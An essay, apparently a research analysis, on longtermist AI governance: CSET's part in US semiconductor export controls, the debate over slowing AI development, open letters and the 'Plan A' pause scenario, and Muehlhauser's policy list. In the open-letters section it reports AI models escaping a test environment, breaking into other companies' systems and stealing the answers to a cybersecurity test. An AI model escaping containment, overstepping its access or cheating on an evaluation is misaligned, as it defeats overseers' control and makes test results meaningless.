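Some people close to longtermist AI governance pushed for semiconductor export controls before settling whether they would do more good than harm. In 2020, Carrick Flynn argued that the United States and its allies should stop selling China the machines that make advanced computer chips. He was working at CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy had launched, and several of his colleagues there later joined the White House. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of the machines and of the most powerful AI chips.

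### From a letter to a rule

On 10 January 2019, in CSET's first month, its director replied to the Commerce Department's request for comments on export controls for emerging technologies, including AI. In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, Matheny (2019) advised against controls on general AI software, which is easy to copy and hard to define in law, and on AI chips, because China would respond by making its own. But he thought controls on chipmaking equipment would probably work. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made over 90% of it, and a single machine for printing circuits onto silicon could cost $120 million.

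Matheny based his warning about chips on an earlier attempt to restrict them. The US government had stopped Intel from supplying processors for TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer, so its builders used a Chinese design instead. TaihuLight was then the world's fastest computer for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and the Chinese processor industry gained a similar amount, along with the experience.

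Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, repeated much of the letter and added that controls on chips could work only if controls on chipmaking equipment came first. If China could still import the machines, a ban on chips would send Chinese buyers to Chinese factories. Without the machines, China would have to keep buying foreign chips, and the countries selling them could refuse particular customers, such as the army.

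In April 2020, Khan and Flynn estimated in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* that strict equipment controls would eventually cut Chinese firms' share of the world's chipmaking capacity from 15.2% to 10.6%. If advanced chips counted for more, the share would fall from 3% to 0.2%. They expected equipment makers to lose little in the long run, because the world would need as many chips as before and factories elsewhere would buy the machines.

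Flynn had written in 2017 that nobody could yet judge most AI policies, and CSET's proposal seems far from that view. But the Commerce Department was already considering controls, so CSET could compare its proposal with what officials might otherwise do. Much of its advice was about what not to restrict. klevanoff, who had criticized Flynn on the forum, had wanted longtermists to engage in this way with policies that others were going to make anyway.

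The question was also narrower than the ones in the essay. Researchers can find out who makes a machine and estimate how long a rival would need to copy it. CSET used such facts in its papers to argue that equipment controls would keep China dependent on imports, and it defended this dependence on grounds of national security and human rights. Showing that controls would keep China dependent does not show whether that dependence would make the arrival of transformative AI safer.

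The proposal then moved into government. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended controls on chipmaking equipment. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which drew on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, Matheny, Saif Khan, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and other CSET alumni had joined the Biden administration by 2021. With the backing of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, they turned their ideas into a plan, which President Biden approved by early 2022.

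The Netherlands and Japan were slow to agree to matching controls, and Nvidia was about to start full production of its H100, then its most powerful AI chip. The administration decided not to wait for its allies and announced its controls on 7 October 2022. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* called them the most expansive export control action in decades.

The table compares the rule with the advice in Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, the fullest version of CSET's proposal.

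| Issue | CSET's advice in January 2021 | The rule of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chipmaking equipment | Refuse nearly all licences | Refuse nearly all licences for Chinese-owned factories that make advanced chips |
| Advanced AI chips | Keep selling them for peaceful commercial use, but refuse dangerous users and uses | Refuse nearly all licences for chips above a set performance |
| Allies | Act together, and avoid acting alone where other suppliers exist | Act alone first, then persuade the allies |

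### How much influence CSET had

The best evidence of CSET's influence is who worked on the rule. Former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect, and the newspaper credits Khan with helping to design the controls. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called CSET and the commission the two most influential institutions outside government. Matheny was also a member of the commission, so the two were not independent of each other.

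Documents in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House under a law that lets the government borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan said he answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

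It is harder to say what would have happened without CSET. Some controls on equipment were likely anyway, though perhaps later or with more gaps. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei and pressed the Netherlands to block exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines. In 2020 it also used the foreign direct product rule, which lets the United States control goods made abroad with American technology. Biden's team had instructions to work on equipment controls as early as the transition, and both parties in Congress welcomed the resulting controls.

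CSET's papers explain the ban on AI chips less well, because they had advised against one. Khan recommended continued sales in January 2021 and then helped design a rule that stopped them. Either he changed his mind or his superiors wanted more than he had proposed. Still, the rule also restricted equipment, which partly met Flynn's condition.

The motives are even less clear. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) called longtermists "key players" in the decision. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule, gave other reasons: nuclear and other weapons, military planning, and surveillance of Chinese citizens. Officials who also worried about the long-term future could have supported the rule for those reasons alone.

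Even so, the ties to longtermists were close. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), written for GovAI and published in March 2021, reviewed the US government's means of influencing AI. Khan was a co-author, and Flynn, Matheny and Luke Muehlhauser provided comments. People from a think tank funded with longtermist money held important posts when the government wrote the rule, but the public evidence does not show that longtermist arguments persuaded anyone above them.

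### How the controls could lower or raise the risk

Most simply, the controls could help by leaving fewer developers able to build the most powerful systems. Fewer developers would then have to agree on any safety measure, and the leaders might feel able to delay a release while they tested it. But they would have to choose to use their lead this way, and a company two years ahead of its Chinese rivals may still hurry because an American competitor is a month behind.

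The controls could also keep the supply chain concentrated in a few countries. Governments might later want every powerful AI chip to carry a device that reports its location. If nearly all such chips depend on American designs, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, those three governments could impose the requirement on most of the world. They would also need China's agreement if China had its own machines and factories.

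Restrictions on chipmaking equipment and on chips may have opposite effects on Chinese chip production. Equipment controls make it harder for China to build a separate supply chain, but a ban on foreign chips gives Chinese firms a reason to buy from domestic makers, whose sales then fund better factories. The net effect depends on which of these is larger.

The controls might also make a race more hostile. Three weeks before the announcement, Sullivan said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies, where it had once aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States would try to hold China back however China behaved. They might then invest more in AI, take more risks to catch up, and distrust any American proposal for joint safety rules.

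A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the value of export controls depends on whether they ruin an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI. Suppose the controls improve the long-term outcome by 6 units if the two countries would never have agreed anyway, but worsen it by 10 units if they ruin an agreement that would otherwise have been reached. If q is the chance that they ruin an agreement, their expected value is 6(1 − q) − 10q, or 6 − 16q, which is positive if q is below 37.5%. Better data on chip production could change the estimate of 6 units, but would help very little in estimating q.

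The controls might also make an agreement more likely, if China came to want one in exchange for access to chips. Partly for this reason, Marsh could not determine in 2025 whether the controls were good or bad overall.

### Muehlhauser's footnote

Muehlhauser was also still undecided about hardware export controls in April 2023. *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)* (Lizka, 2023) reposted his list of policies that he tentatively expected to reduce the risk. He deliberately left hardware export controls off the list, noting in a footnote that the government had already introduced major ones and that they had "both pros and cons" from his perspective.

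He did not spell out the cons. Among the pros, he thought the controls might be a necessary complement to some of his recommendations, such as tracking advanced chips and licensing large groups of them. He singled out the controls on equipment, which help preserve a single supply chain for later safeguards. This is a good reason to value them, but it depends on governments adding the safeguards.

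He also thought the October rule might show how global regulation could begin, with the United States acting first and then persuading other influential countries to join. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to join by the end of January 2023. But they were allies under heavy American pressure, and their companies risked losing sales rather than the ability to build advanced AI. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of whether China would accept a rule that the United States had written first.

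Muehlhauser warned that technically skilled officials would have to keep the controls up to date, and the controls did soon need revising. Nvidia designed two chips, the A800 and H800, that it could still legally sell in China. The Commerce Department banned their sale there in October 2023, after months of argument between agencies about where to set the limit. In December 2024 it restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need. The following month it issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which ran to more than 200 pages and set up a worldwide system for controlling chip sales.

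### Changes in US licensing

The second Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025. It also banned the sale of Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip, to China, then reversed the ban in August in return for 15% of the revenue. By early September the Commerce Department had approved licences for some Chinese customers. Trump said he might also allow a version of Nvidia's next chip, the B300, with its performance cut by 30% to 50%.

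Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, told The Wire China that even at half its normal performance, a B300 would beat the H100. Chinese companies could make up for the lower speed by buying more chips. Roughly 20,000 half-speed chips would do similar work to 10,000 full-speed ones, though they would use more electricity and lose some time to communication between chips. Khan said unlimited sales of such a chip would amount to cancelling the policy.

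Some of the changes tightened the controls. In late August the administration announced that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licences to send equipment to their own factories in China. The bureau had lost at least 30% of its export policy and licensing staff, which one former official compared to running "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Licensing had also slowed so much that tens of thousands of applications were waiting, which kept chips and tools from Chinese buyers whatever the official policy was.

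The government's aims had changed too. Biden's officials had always described the controls as a matter of national security, but in 2025 the Trump administration began using them in trade negotiations. In May it restricted exports of chip design software after China held back rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. It lifted the restriction in July, when China resumed some sales. This shows that both governments will bargain over controls, though this bargain was about supplies, not AI safety.

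### Chinese chips and Chinese models

The controls seem to have held back Chinese chipmaking. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. But the department had an interest in showing that its policy worked. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, criticised the Biden controls for assuming that China could not make enough chips to export.

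Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) put the best Chinese chips about five years behind the leading ones. In 2020, Khan and Flynn had estimated about the same gap for the most advanced process at China's leading chipmaker. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, but they suggest that China had not closed the gap despite large subsidies. It might not have closed the gap even without the controls, since the industry was already finding each new generation of chips harder to make. Chinese chipmakers had not fallen to the 0.2% share in the forecast either, but that forecast assumed controls on much older equipment than the 2022 rule covered.

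This is also some evidence about the danger that Matheny and Flynn saw in a chip ban. Chinese firms had a stronger reason to make their own AI chips after 2022, but they could not make nearly enough. That fits Flynn's view that equipment controls would prevent a repeat of TaihuLight. Three years is too short to settle this, though, because Khan expected China to need at least a decade to develop the most advanced chipmaking machines.

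The controls did much less to keep Chinese developers from the frontier of AI research. By late 2026 the best openly released AI models were Chinese and only some months behind the best American ones, even though China was about five years behind in chips. Chinese companies had bought large numbers of the chips that remained legal, and Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024. Evidence of smuggling is also growing, though Nvidia's chief executive denied it.

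Another explanation is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer can put millions of questions to an American system and train on the answers, which takes far less computing power than making the same discoveries independently. Muehlhauser had seen the danger in 2023, when he suggested restricting outside access to the most powerful models as well as their export.

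In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled its models. Companies often distill their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Chinese developers rely on it, because few companies disclose all their training data.

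If distillation accounts for most of Chinese developers' progress, chip controls cannot keep China far behind while its companies can still learn from American models. The controls may still limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run and how easily those companies could take the lead, since a developer that relies on distillation needs a stronger model to copy. If distillation is only a small factor, Chinese developers are closer to being able to lead on their own, and the controls have achieved less.

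In either case, a lead of some months would not give American developers much time to slow down for safety. Marsh's Plan B, in which the US government uses its lead to work on alignment, needs at least a year.

### Whether the sign is clearer

One downside of the controls, a hostile reaction from China, is now easier to see. Khan had listed Chinese limits on exports of rare earths and gallium among the possible responses, and had called the risk from gallium moderate. After the controls began, China restricted American access to a growing range of critical minerals. The trade war was under way before 2022, so the controls did not cause all of these restrictions.

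The controls' effect on the danger from AI is still disputed. In the forum thread *[Linkpost] Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, a commenter rejected most of Jacobin's claims about economic damage but agreed that CSET had contributed a great deal and that tensions had risen. The commenter wrote that whether the controls had been a good idea, given what people knew at the time, probably depended on one's views about existential risk from AI. The evidence since then has mostly concerned chips and trade, so it shows more about how strongly the controls affect China than about whether the effect is good in the long run.

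The case for the equipment controls is stronger than the case for the chip ban. The equipment controls restrict the part of the supply chain that is hardest to copy, and they keep open the possibility of adding safeguards to chips later. The chip ban gave China a strong reason to build a separate industry, and it produced a smaller lead in AI than its supporters might have hoped. This judgement assumes that hostility between the US and China would have been nearly as great without the controls. Someone who thinks the controls spoiled a real chance of cooperation could reasonably oppose both.

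CSET's research helped the government choose between controls. Within two years of the think tank's launch, it had given officials reasons to concentrate on equipment and leave general AI software alone. CSET could work this quickly because it did not try to settle whether a Chinese disadvantage would make transformative AI safer. Its researchers also took their knowledge into government, much as Flynn had advised in 2017.

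He had been more worried then that early policies would be hard to undo. But the Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule within four months and allowed H20 sales again after a short ban. The rules were easier to reverse than their effects, because a licence for Nvidia does not close a Chinese chip factory or restore Chinese officials' trust in American suppliers.

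## Whether to slow AI development

One hope behind the chip controls was that American developers would use their lead to slow down and work on safety. Longtermists disagreed about whether slowing down would help. Muehlhauser's *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* reports that the field's veterans were divided in 2021 on basic questions, including whether faster or slower AI progress would be less dangerous. Many other judgements depend on the answer, since licensing laws and research subsidies both slightly change the speed of progress.

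### How speed could help or harm

The main argument for slowing down, which Muehlhauser had noted in 2020, is that researchers and governments need time to prepare. In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez pointed out on the forum LessWrong that a delay gives this time to everyone at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 people work on alignment and transformative AI is ten years away. One of them would contribute ten years of work by then. If she instead delayed the technology by 12 days, the 300 researchers together would gain about ten years of work. But someone who accidentally brought AI forward by 12 days would cancel out about ten years of a colleague's work.

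One objection is that a slowdown may affect only the developers who agree to it. If the careful companies are six months ahead of the careless ones and safety advocates persuade them to wait nine months, a careless company will build advanced AI first, six months later than a careful one would have.

Another problem is unused computing power, which Dafoe called an overhang. Suppose the computing power available to developers doubles every year, and they stop training larger systems for three years while factories keep making chips. When they start again, they can use eight times as much computing power. Abilities that would have arrived over three years may then arrive almost at once, and nobody will have had a chance to study the systems in between.

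Some people accepted that developers should slow down but thought 2022 was too early. A developer with a year's lead can use it only once, and a year of studying nearly dangerous systems probably teaches more than a year of studying weak ones.

Others feared conflict with AI researchers, whose help any safety measure would need. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) quotes the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected a campaign for regulation to fail and to leave AI researchers thinking of safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". An older argument, which Grace had not heard recently, was that a delay would leave people exposed for longer to other catastrophes that advanced AI could protect them from.

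Several of these objections apply only to some kinds of slowdown. A treaty binding every developer would not give a careless one the lead, and limiting chip production would reduce the overhang.

### The 2022 debate about buying time

Larsen and colleagues thought about half of alignment researchers should work on buying time, compared with the roughly 20% who were doing so. They believed that progress in alignment depended on a few exceptional people, each perhaps 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median researcher, and that most other researchers could do more good by giving those people more time. They thought extra time would be most valuable at the end, when researchers could use near-human AI systems as assistants and a year of work might be worth five to ten years of research as it was done in 2022.

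Larsen and colleagues mostly wanted to influence companies. Researchers would hold conferences with company staff, write papers showing that theoretical dangers occur in real systems, and develop tests for dangerous behaviour. A company that saw an alarming test result might then delay a release, and others might follow. Larsen and colleagues admitted that they knew little about governance. A commenter called Mau warned that antitrust law might prevent companies from agreeing to slow down, and thought readers were overlooking what governments could do.

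Larsen thought the strongest argument against the proposal was the risk of losing the lead to less careful developers. He and his co-authors guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others were more than six months ahead of such developers. They thought slowing only the most careful of the leading companies would probably do harm if progress depended mainly on scale. But they considered slowing the whole field robustly good, for example by getting every company to publish fewer technical results.

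Oliver Habryka, the Long-Term Future Fund manager who was sceptical of policy work, replied that the world would become "a lot worse" if more people took this advice. He did not object to buying time as such, which he considered one of the best things he could do himself. But he expected most people to do it badly, for several reasons:

- Advocates would be tempted to exaggerate or lie, which would drive honest people away and muddle everyone's thinking, including their own.
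- People who heard how powerful AI would be might want to help build it.
- Vague concern about safety would turn into a fight over who controls AI, and would lead to bad rules.

If the second of these effects is strong enough, trying to gain time leaves less of it. Habryka gave little evidence of the effect's size, but Grace also noted that many people from the safety community had gone on to make AI more capable, and that some ran companies doing this work.

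Another commenter thought that anyone the post persuaded to switch was probably unsuited to the work, because they had only just realized that strategy mattered. A third supported the work but was unsure even of "the sign of interventions people I trust pursue".

### Grace's essay

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, published an essay about slowing AI on 22 December 2022. When she asked people in the safety community about the idea, they usually answered "of course not" and then avoided the subject, though the same people treated the enormous difficulty of alignment as a reason to work very hard on it. Grace tentatively favoured slowing AI but was undecided about whether any near-term measure was a good idea, and she mainly asked people to think about it.

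She suspected that many of the reasons for avoiding the subject had little to do with the merits of slowing AI. The phrase "slow down AI" made some people think of sabotage or terrorism, and others of an impossibly harmonious world government. Some hoped that AI would cure ageing in time to save them. Others disliked sounding like opponents of technology or getting in the way of their friends' work. If she was right, the group's long silence is only weak evidence that its members had weighed the arguments and found them balanced.

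Grace first argued that restraint in developing technology is common. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement. She took such cases as evidence that the economic forces behind a technology are weaker than people think.

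She then used a simple game to question whether AI development is an arms race. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful AI system, and a player who builds gives up 1 unit. If only one builds, that player takes 10 units from the other. But building might also destroy everything, in which case each player loses 10 units, whether one or both of them built. If neither builds, both get 0.

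| Chance that building destroys everything | You build alone | Both build | Only your rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | −11 | −10 |

In the first row, building is your best choice regardless of what your rival does, as in a classic arms race. In the middle row, it is best to do the same as your rival, and in the last row, it is best never to build. More generally, if p is the chance of destruction, building alone gives you 9 − 20p, and building alongside a rival gives you −1 − 10p. It is therefore best to build if p is below 45%, to copy your rival if p is between 45% and 90%, and not to build if p is above 90%.

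So having a rival is not always a reason to race. But the players may disagree about p. If your rival thinks p is 5%, he will build whatever you do. Even if you think p is 60%, you then do better by building too, because −7 is better than −10. Disagreement about the danger can therefore start a race that neither player would want if both accepted the higher estimate.

Grace also tried a more complicated model, in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one version, a player's best choice was to put all their effort into safety, even though the chance of doom was only 7% and the rival was racing. Half the benefit of the player's safety work went to the rival, and this was worth more to the player than the lost chance of winning. Grace did not think the models were very good, but they showed that the answer depends on quantities that are unknown.

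She rejected the idea that asking for slower progress betrays AI researchers. Most of them do not want to destroy the world, and the median researcher in one survey put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5% to 10%. People outside the safety community could also campaign for a slowdown without damaging that community's friendships with AI researchers.

Grace's reply about regulation was less convincing. Some people worried that officials did not understand AI well enough to regulate it, and she answered that ignorant regulations slow things down all the time, usually by accident. That may be true, but a clumsy rule could still do harm if it mainly slowed the careful companies that obeyed it.

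She did not try to settle whether faster progress might be safer because it is smoother, or because it leaves more time to study advanced systems. She knew of no decisive analysis and thought these arguments could support either faster or slower progress.

### The open letters

OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before Grace's essay, and the argument soon became public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

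The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, asked for much less in May 2023. Its one-sentence statement called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reported that hundreds of experts had signed, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. These three company leaders had not signed the request for a six-month pause.

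In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed the statement, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians from the left and right.

Pressure to slow down then grew inside the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes two events shortly before the next letter. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a global pause. It said its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code, and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped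 from a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, from which they stole the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

A week later, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research if that became necessary, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). By 4 August the letter had more than 1,300 signatories, and Congressman Josh Gottheimer had endorsed it in *STATEMENT* (Gottheimer, 2026).

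OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter, but an early count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) suggests that only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the letter is better evidence of what scientific leaders think than of what ordinary employees think.

Some critics wanted more than the letter asked for. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought it played down the danger. If experts disagreed in the same way about the safety of a bridge, he wrote, someone would close it immediately. In thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denied that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. He thought the situation was so dangerous that a company should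 stop even if it was the only one, and that stopping would make it easier for others to follow. His view corresponds to the last row of Grace's game. Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that the companies pause at once.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further than the letter he had signed, saying he hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

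### Low-regret preparations

The employees had not explained what pacing would involve. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggested a way to do it. Khan had earlier helped design the chip export controls. They proposed that experts identify in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too dangerous. If companies crossed one of these thresholds, the government would give them incentives to move people and chips to safety work, or to spreading existing AI through the economy. This could slow the riskiest research while innovation continued elsewhere.

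Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, were still not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. They therefore looked for preparations that would be worthwhile either way, and set five tests for them:

- Target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- Slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- Keep costs low, or bring clear benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous.
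- Avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- Avoid creating a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse.

One recommendation was to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing AI, at least $84 million a year. Another was to set up a consortium to develop ways for rival governments to check how each other's chips are used. Even by optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on such methods.

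Someone who doubts that slowing AI is good might still support building the ability to slow it. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that a slowdown would do 10 units of good and a 70% chance that it would do 10 units of harm. Its expected value is −4, so she opposes it. But if she expects to learn which is true before anyone has to decide, the ability to slow AI is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 units, minus the value of the resources used to prepare. This assumes that the government would slow AI only if the evidence showed that doing so would be good. If it would slow AI whatever the evidence showed, the expected value is −4 again.

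One of the seven areas for action was to extend the American lead over China to allow more time to manage the risks. This is hard to call low-regret, since it could provoke China in the same way as the chip controls. A reader also asked how the United States could extend its lead without continuing the research that pacing was meant to limit.

### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, shortly before the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project published a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a forecast, and in it superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), one of its six authors was Thomas Larsen, who had argued for buying time in 2022. Scott Alexander, a blogger who had set out reasons against slowing AI in 2022, contributed some of the writing and described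 the plan in *Introducing Plan A*. It works roughly like this:

1. The two governments take joint control of where new AI chips go, which is feasible because few companies design or make them.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The authors estimate that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move these chips to data centres that both countries can inspect, using monitoring technology that would take one or two years to develop.
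4. Companies keep training better systems, under a limit that rises at the same time in both countries. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most brilliant people.
5. Under heavy guard, those systems help to solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence.

The authors also considered what would happen if progress were too slow. The agreement might collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might use them to build a dangerous system, though the authors think this would take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, until small groups could build such a system unnoticed. The authors therefore wanted to finish within a decade or two. They asked how long a delay should last, which is easier to work on than whether slower progress is better in general.

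Even with this slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes stricter limits. The United States and China would again lead the agreement and track chips, but they would also cap the computing power used in training and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence. These limits would remain until such work could continue safely. This plan avoids relying on very capable AI systems to solve alignment, but the agreement might have to last much longer.

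Plan A depends on unusually good politics. It assumes that the American government will make only good choices, while other governments will cheat when it suits them. One reader of the announcement thought a government convinced of the danger would simply take over the AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good even to people who probably wouldn't listen.

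### Which objections were answered

The fear of a quarrel with AI researchers seems much less justified than it did in 2022. More than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for the means to slow AI development, and two of the companies have supported them. People outside the field were also easier to persuade than many longtermists had expected.

Nobody has refuted the argument about losing the lead, but advocates of slowing have changed their proposals because of it. Larsen's 2022 post was mostly about persuading a few companies, whereas Plan A binds both the United States and China and lets each inspect the other. The objection still applies to companies that slow down alone, and it will also apply to governments until they can reliably check each other's chips.

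The wish for smooth progress was once used to argue for speed, but it now partly supports slowing down. In 2022, some people thought that pushing ahead would spread progress out and prevent a later jump. By 2026, many employees feared that automated research would cause such a jump. Anyone who values smooth progress now has a reason to slow that research.

The overhang argument lost mostly because its opponents outnumbered its supporters. None of the four open letters answered it, and Plan A addresses it only while the agreement lasts. If the agreement collapsed in its eighth year, both countries might have far more chips than when they signed it and could start a faster race than the one they had stopped.

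The majority also went against Habryka's warning. Nobody has shown whether years of public alarm slowed AI down or drew more people and money into it. By 2026, companies whose leaders had signed the extinction statement were racing one another, much as he would have predicted, but ChatGPT's commercial success could have caused the same race without any warnings.

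## Luke Muehlhauser's twelve policy ideas and the change of 2023

In October and November 2022, while longtermists were arguing about whether to slow AI down, the think tank Rethink Priorities ran a survey for Open Philanthropy, asking people who knew AI governance well what the field should aim for. OpenAI released ChatGPT after the survey closed. Luke Muehlhauser had long doubted that anyone could name many clearly good goals, but about five months after the survey closed, he published a list of twelve policies that he thought would probably help.

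### The survey of late 2022

Michael Aird and Max Räuker, under the forum names MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), invited 229 people to take their *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* and received 107 replies, or 47%. They hoped the survey would add to the field's strategic clarity.

They asked each respondent for a "theory of victory", a main plan for how humanity could get through the arrival of transformative AI with lasting good results. They also asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe and when transformative AI would arrive. The part most relevant to sign uncertainty was a list of 53 intermediate goals, each more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. Respondents reported how they would feel about funding going to each goal, and could suggest others.

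People's views on funding a goal don't by themselves show what they think of its sign. Someone who opposes funding work on chip tracking might doubt its sign, believing it would do harm, or might instead think that it would never succeed or that somebody else was already paying for it.

In the public post, MichaelA and MaxRa did not name the goals on which respondents agreed most or least. For those details, readers had to request access to a folder and follow a policy on sharing its contents. In July 2023 MichaelA opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed, but the sharing policy stayed in place. The survey could therefore help funders choose grants, but it was less useful to outsiders who wanted to check whether the field's doubts were well founded.

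The answers also dated quickly. In a later comment on *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, one of the researchers regretted running it before ChatGPT and the events that followed, which had opened "various policy windows". Some of the survey's omissions may now seem odd.

### The twelve ideas

In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (17 April 2023), Muehlhauser quoted his own statement from two years earlier that it was difficult to know which intermediate goals would clearly help. "Much has changed since then", he wrote, and listed twelve policies that he tentatively expected to reduce existential risk. Most of them concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time.

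Two of the ideas were about computing hardware. The government would track advanced chips and require a licence to bring together enough of them to train a frontier model. It would also require security features on the chips. These could show, without revealing trade secrets, whether the owner was obeying the rules, limit how many chips could work together, or let someone shut a chip down remotely. Muehlhauser thought other rules might be useless without tracking, because a developer could train a model on undeclared chips.

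He also wanted to require developers to get a licence for each frontier model, so that the government would know who was building one and could more easily enforce other requirements. A related idea was to limit the spread of the most dangerous systems by controlling exports of frontier models, for example those trained with as much computing power as $1 billion could buy in 2023.

Muehlhauser proposed strict security for computers, buildings and staff, starting while a model was still in training, because a thief who copied the model could avoid any condition its developer had accepted. He also wanted the government to fund research on defending computer systems, and thought that even loosely targeted funding would help.

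Developers would have to test frontier models for safety and let an independent auditor do some of the testing. Muehlhauser wanted public money for certain research on alignment, model evaluation and interpretability (the study of what happens inside models). But he warned that vaguely defined grants could pay for work that made AI more capable, widening the gap between what AI could do and what anyone could control. A narrow exemption from antitrust law would let rival companies cooperate on safety and security.

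Two more ideas would change what happens after an accident. Developers would report certain incidents and near misses, as airlines do, and a regulator could keep many of the reports confidential. Clearer liability for physical or financial harm would give companies a reason to spend more on safety. Carrick Flynn had asked in 2017 whether developers should pay for accidents even when they had not been negligent. Muehlhauser left that open, since a law could make liability clear either way.

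The last idea was an emergency off switch for large groups of chips and for training runs. It could be a power cutoff with no network connection, so that an attacker could not disable it remotely. Muehlhauser believed that most data centres had no such switch, and noted that the lack of one had worsened a fire at a data centre in Strasbourg.

Several of these policies depend on one another. If a government licensed models but did not track chips, an honest developer would wait for permission while a dishonest one trained in secret. The licensing law might then do harm, even though licensing and tracking together would do good. Anyone judging whether one of these policies would help or harm therefore has to guess which of the others will pass.

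### Caveats and omissions

Muehlhauser wrote that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, and that each could do more harm than good even if he was right about the general strategic situation. None was detailed enough to implement immediately, though experts had begun drafting most of them. He explained little of his reasoning and added that the list "shouldn't" convince anyone. A reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would publish more of the reasoning, but nobody answered in the thread.

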